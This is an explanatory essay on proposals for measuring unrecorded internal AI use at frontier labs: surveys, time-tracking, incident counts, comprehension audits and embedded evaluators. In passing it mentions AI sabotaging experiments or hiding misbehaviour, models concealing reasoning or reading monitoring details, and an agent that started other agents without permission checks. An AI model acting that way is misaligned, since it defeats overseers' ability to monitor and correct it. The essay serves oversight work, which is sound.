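One proposal is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, and how they oversaw its work. A company could attach the survey to the approval form for a training run, while staff still remember any advice they took from chats that left no transcript. But researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations,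 and anyone who took advice from a forbidden personal account has another reason not to report it. Chan and colleagues list the survey among the easiest metrics to start with, yet elsewhere rate its feasibility as only low to moderate, because a company must first decide which decisions count as high-stakes.

Tracking researchers' time would be a better way to find unrecorded use. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen as, for example, designing experiments, prompting an assistant or reviewing its output. It could count time with a rival's chatbot as easily as time with the company's own tools, though it would miss use on a phone. If it found that researchers spent 1,000 hours in a month prompting AI, but the sessions in the company's transcripts accounted for only 850, then about 15% of that time went to sessions the company had no record of. Chan and colleagues don't suggest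 this comparison, but their time-tracking metric would make it possible.

The drawback is that the program would record everything on an employee's screen, including a message to her doctor. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and would report only medians and averages across all researchers. An employer could also delete the screen data after classifying it. Those steps would keep her private information from readers of the report, but she would still have to trust her employer with the raw data.

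A list of AI permissions would be much less intrusive. For each important action, such as changing production code or starting a training run, the company would state how much human approval an AI system needs and note any exceptions. The list would show which kinds of unrecorded session matter most, although it wouldn't identify the sessions themselves. An unrecorded session with an agent that can launch training runs is more worrying than one with an assistant that can only answer questions. But practice can differ from policy. An agent at Anthropic that was following outdated instructions started more agents without the usual permission checks. An accurate list of the rules would not have revealed this.

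Companies would also count incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. They would record how they detected each incident and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The method of detection is especially useful because, if most incidents are discovered through visible damage, monitoring is probably missing less obvious ones. A low count can be misleading, since a company that examines little of its AI use will find few incidents.

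The last of the five, which Chan and colleagues expect to take the most effort, is a retrospective on defects. The company would take random samples of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs of how a training run was monitored. It would then record who reviewed each one, what was wrong with it, how serious the fault was and how long people took to find it. If six of 120 outputs that got a close human review later proved defective, compared with 12 of 80 that got only a glance, the defect rates would be 5% and 15%, which would suggest that close review is worth the time.

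This works only for outputs that the company knows came from AI. If a researcher pastes an assistant's analysis into a memo, it looks like her own work, and its faults will make human work seem less reliable than it is. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as one way to mark AI-generated code. Advice would be harder to label in this way.

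Some of these figures could reveal a company's strategy or vulnerabilities, so Chan and colleagues want governments to collect the decision and incident metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. Totals give limited protection in such a small industry. If four companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the combined figure for the other three. Broad categories would help but would give less detail.

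Accuracy is a harder problem, because companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside organisations could run the surveys using a common protocol. Bodkin and colleagues also object that no metric comes with a level at which a company has to stop. They are right, but a company would struggle to set a sensible level without knowing how much use it fails to record.

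### A list of questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues ask developers to answer 15 questions, in four categories, about the models they use for privileged work such as AI research, training data and safety testing.

| Category | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing for running models that goes to them; important differences in ability from public models |
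| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety measures | Safeguards such as monitoring and logging; how the company tests them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses; how it updates its practices; who has access |

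They would prioritise four questions because the answers are valuable and fairly easy to provide. Developers would say which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, what safety measures they have, and what share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews.

Logging appears only as an example of a safety measure, so a company could answer that it logs interactions without saying whether it records 99% of them or 60%. It could also answer the question about human review precisely and still leave out everything researchers do outside the training pipeline. Asking what share of internal sessions leaves a transcript, and how the company knows, would fix this.

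Developers would report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changed significantly, whichever came sooner. If a company reported on 1 March and began using a model to write training data on 10 April, it would report again then instead of on 30 May. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a model's system card, which could omit internal work that didn't contribute to that model. They concede that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports or file them improperly.

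A description of where models work in the training pipeline could give competitors ideas, and details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. The proposed solution is for companies to publish a summary and send the details to regulators or outside evaluators, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. Companies could also delay some disclosures. These measures are reasonable for most of the questions. Publishing the share of sessions without a transcript would reveal very little about how a company trains its models.

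Concerns about reputation are harder to address. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish findings could discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, since a company that never looks has nothing embarrassing to disclose. They suggest that reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. That should make companies more willing to look, although the public would have to trust that someone acted on the findings.

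They also accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think companies have weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later hold a false statement against them. This argument works for claims that leave evidence, but it is much less convincing for unrecorded use, because a regulator would need the missing evidence to show that a statement was false.

Charnock and colleagues don't estimate what the reports would cost, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models and reconciles different teams' records. That work could also help the company discover models that its logging system doesn't cover.

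### Means, motive and opportunity

The law lets developers decide most of what goes into a report on internal risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, offers a template that would suit the laws of California, New York and the EU. The developer would build a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that its use of a system is acceptably safe. It would consider whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm undetected, then do the same for employees and contractors.

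Evidence about a model's means includes its skill at AI research and its ability to hide its reasoning. Evidence about its motive includes experiments in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unwatched, and misbehaviour that staff have seen in ordinary use. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on how well the company monitors it. For insiders, the developer would report how much more help an internal model gives them than a public one, its own staff vetting and records of security violations, and how many people have each level of access.

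Unrecorded use most directly weakens the argument about opportunity. If a company argues that monitoring would catch a model tampering with training data, that argument doesn't cover scripts that bypass the monitoring. Unrecorded use also weakens the evidence about motive. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for reporting odd behaviour, but staff can't report behaviour that they didn't see and that nobody recorded.

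They expect the argument from means to fail soonest as models improve. In the long run they think motive will matter most, because a capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. Records remain just as important, because a developer that relies on its model's good character needs to know how the model behaves in daily work.

One of their reporting standards could expose missing records. Under it, a company that omits one of the listed kinds of evidence should explain why that evidence would be uninformative, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A developer with no figures on logging would then have to justify not having them. The company's report should also include the strongest arguments against its conclusion.

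If a change significantly undermined the safety case, the developer would send a full update within 14 days. A change that affected only part of the argument would need a shorter update, also within 14 days. Otherwise the developer would report every three months, and could mostly reaffirm the previous report if little had changed. It could also reuse recent tests to reduce the work.

The template concentrates on systems riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because they are more capable or have fewer safeguards. It would usually not cover everyday uses, such as a researcher asking the public model for advice on an experiment. It also leaves out honest failures, such as a model writing incorrect code because the task is too hard for it. Many of the mistakes that a transcript would help to trace are of this kind.

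The main objection to publishing such a report is that details of access controls and monitoring could help a malicious employee. Delaney and colleagues would put the section on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the published part. The annex is a sensible precaution, but the public would then learn least about how the company records its own staff's use of AI.

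### Explaining the work without AI

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers.

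Someone on the team must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code's behavior and the process behind it. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. Auditors ask what people understood when they approved the work, and anyone who learned an answer afterwards must disclose that they did.

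The audit can find gaps in a team's understanding that a reviewer of the finished code might miss. For example, nobody on the team may know that an agent's filter for duplicate documents drops the newer version. The audit can reveal such gaps whether or not the agent's session was logged, although it can't recover a missing transcript.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the team must stop developing the contribution, and nothing that depends on it can be released, even inside the company, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problems. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release its work and roll back affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

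Auditors can examine only a sample. If 10% of contributions would fail, the chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 0.9. The chance that 22 in a row pass is 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10%, so 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits needed at three failure rates:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
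|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers suit the main problem the audits address, a general loss of understanding, but are less suited to rare failures. If 1% of contributions would fail, 22 audits would have about a 20% chance of finding one, and the company would need 230 audits for a 90% chance. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised half, 22 audits at a 10% failure rate would have about a 68% chance of finding one. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing work that looks risky, but such a sample would not give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate.

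The proposed pilot consists of 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time outside auditors. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and setting up access. Most of the staff time would go to four people attending each 90-minute meeting. No developer has reported running such a pilot. Even a clean result could mean either that staff understand their work well or that the test is too easy.

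Preparing for audits would take more time than the meetings themselves, because researchers would have to study much more of what their agents produce. If that took one day in five, the company would lose far more time than the pilot's 150 hours. Bodkin and colleagues consider this pressure to understand the work a benefit. But a developer whose rivals don't run audits may see it as a reason to weaken its own, so Bodkin and colleagues ultimately favour a law requiring all developers to run them.

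Because staff could cram before the meeting, auditors would prepare in secret, give short notice and follow up on answers that sounded rehearsed. Junior researchers could also be blamed for systems that no individual could fully understand, so the proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and forbids companies from using a failed audit in discipline or performance reviews. Managers may find that rule hard to follow when a failed audit has delayed a major release, which is one reason to have an outside body hear complaints.

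Auditors choose their cases from code changes, experiments and other traces, so they may never learn of an experiment that an assistant talked someone out of running. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that covert projects could escape detection. Large projects would be hard to hide because they need computing power that the company tracks, but advice from a chat needs almost none.

### Internal audit

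A developer could have its own staff carry out comprehension audits or check its logging directly. Schuett argued in 2025 that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Internal auditors already work under the company's confidentiality rules and know its tools. They could compare researchers' accounts of their recent AI use with the company's records without showing any prompts to outsiders.

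Internal auditors lack independence, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that managers may press them to overlook a problem that would delay a release. They propose that auditors withdraw from cases they have worked on and rotate between teams. A review board would also check the auditors' standards and coverage. These measures reduce leniency towards colleagues, but the company can still choose not to act on a bad result.

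Outside certification only partly helps. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the standard checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. By the same logic, a company could have a certified record-keeping process that its researchers routinely work around.

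An internal audit is still the cheapest way to get a first estimate of unrecorded use, and a company could do one next month. The audit's figures would be more believable if someone outside the company could repeat part of it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that fully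 improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

The case for such access is strong where internal use is concerned. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its internal deployments, or what the model did while it helped to build its successor. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

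Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models develop in training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees. The company began giving METR this kind of access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace.

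Six people can't read all of a large company's transcripts, but they could test specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. This method would suit a claim that the company keeps a transcript of every session with an unreleased model, because a single missing session would disprove it. Evaluators could also check Anthropic's promise of comprehensive central records by January 2027. They couldn't test a vague claim, such as that the company takes monitoring seriously.

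Employee-like access wouldn't let evaluators see a researcher's personal account or the scripts in a private folder, since ordinary employees can't see these either. To estimate how much use goes unrecorded, evaluators would need further access, such as the company's counts of the text its models generate, or permission to interview staff in confidence. The published descriptions leave unclear whether evaluators would get this. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

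OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessment on 22 September. Bodkin and colleagues cite them as a commitment to employee-like access, and add that neither OpenAI's commitment nor Anthropic's includes testing whether staff understand their work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He hopes it will lead to something stronger. Assessors who see only what a project requires are unlikely to find use that the company itself has overlooked, though a limited investigation can still be valuable.

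The usual objection is that the evaluator may not be independent. An evaluator that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to play down missing logs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

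Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Legislation would address part of this objection if it let someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators. Bank supervision is a good precedent for this because a bank can't replace a supervisor it dislikes. Until such a law exists, developers can dismiss the evaluators they invite in.

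Trade secrets limit what evaluators can disclose publicly. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company can leave a conclusion alone and remove much of the evidence for it, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Anthropic would have a much weaker reason to redact the share of internal sessions that leave no transcript, because a competitor could learn little from that figure about how to build a better model.

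### When checking drives work off the record

Each of these proposals makes recorded use of AI a little more burdensome for the researcher. Software times her prompts, a report includes a count of her agent's mistakes, and an auditor may ask about an exchange she has forgotten. She can avoid some of this by using a chatbot on her phone instead.

Companies that report only the incidents they find also have an incentive to examine fewer sessions. Suppose one developer examines 10,000 sessions and finds 20 incidents, while another of the same size examines 2,000 and finds four. Their agents misbehave equally often, but the second company reports a fifth as many incidents and so appears safer. Publishing the number of sessions examined would correct the comparison, and publishing an estimate of how many sessions left no record would correct it further.

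Comprehension audits at least make missing evidence count against a team. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors note when expected documents are missing and ask for other proof that people understood the work. If the audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though it had failed the audit. A company could apply the same rule to important research by refusing to use a training set or a safety result until the team produces transcripts of the AI sessions behind it. This would give researchers a practical reason to keep them, though the rule would be excessive for a casual question about a plotting library.

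Punishing people who admit to unrecorded use would probably backfire, because fewer people would admit to it in the next survey. The ban on using failed audits in performance reviews could also cover transcripts and time-tracking data. Companies can also make recorded use easier than unrecorded use. When Google let its engineers use Claude through its own coding platform, those who preferred Claude no longer had to bypass the company to use it.
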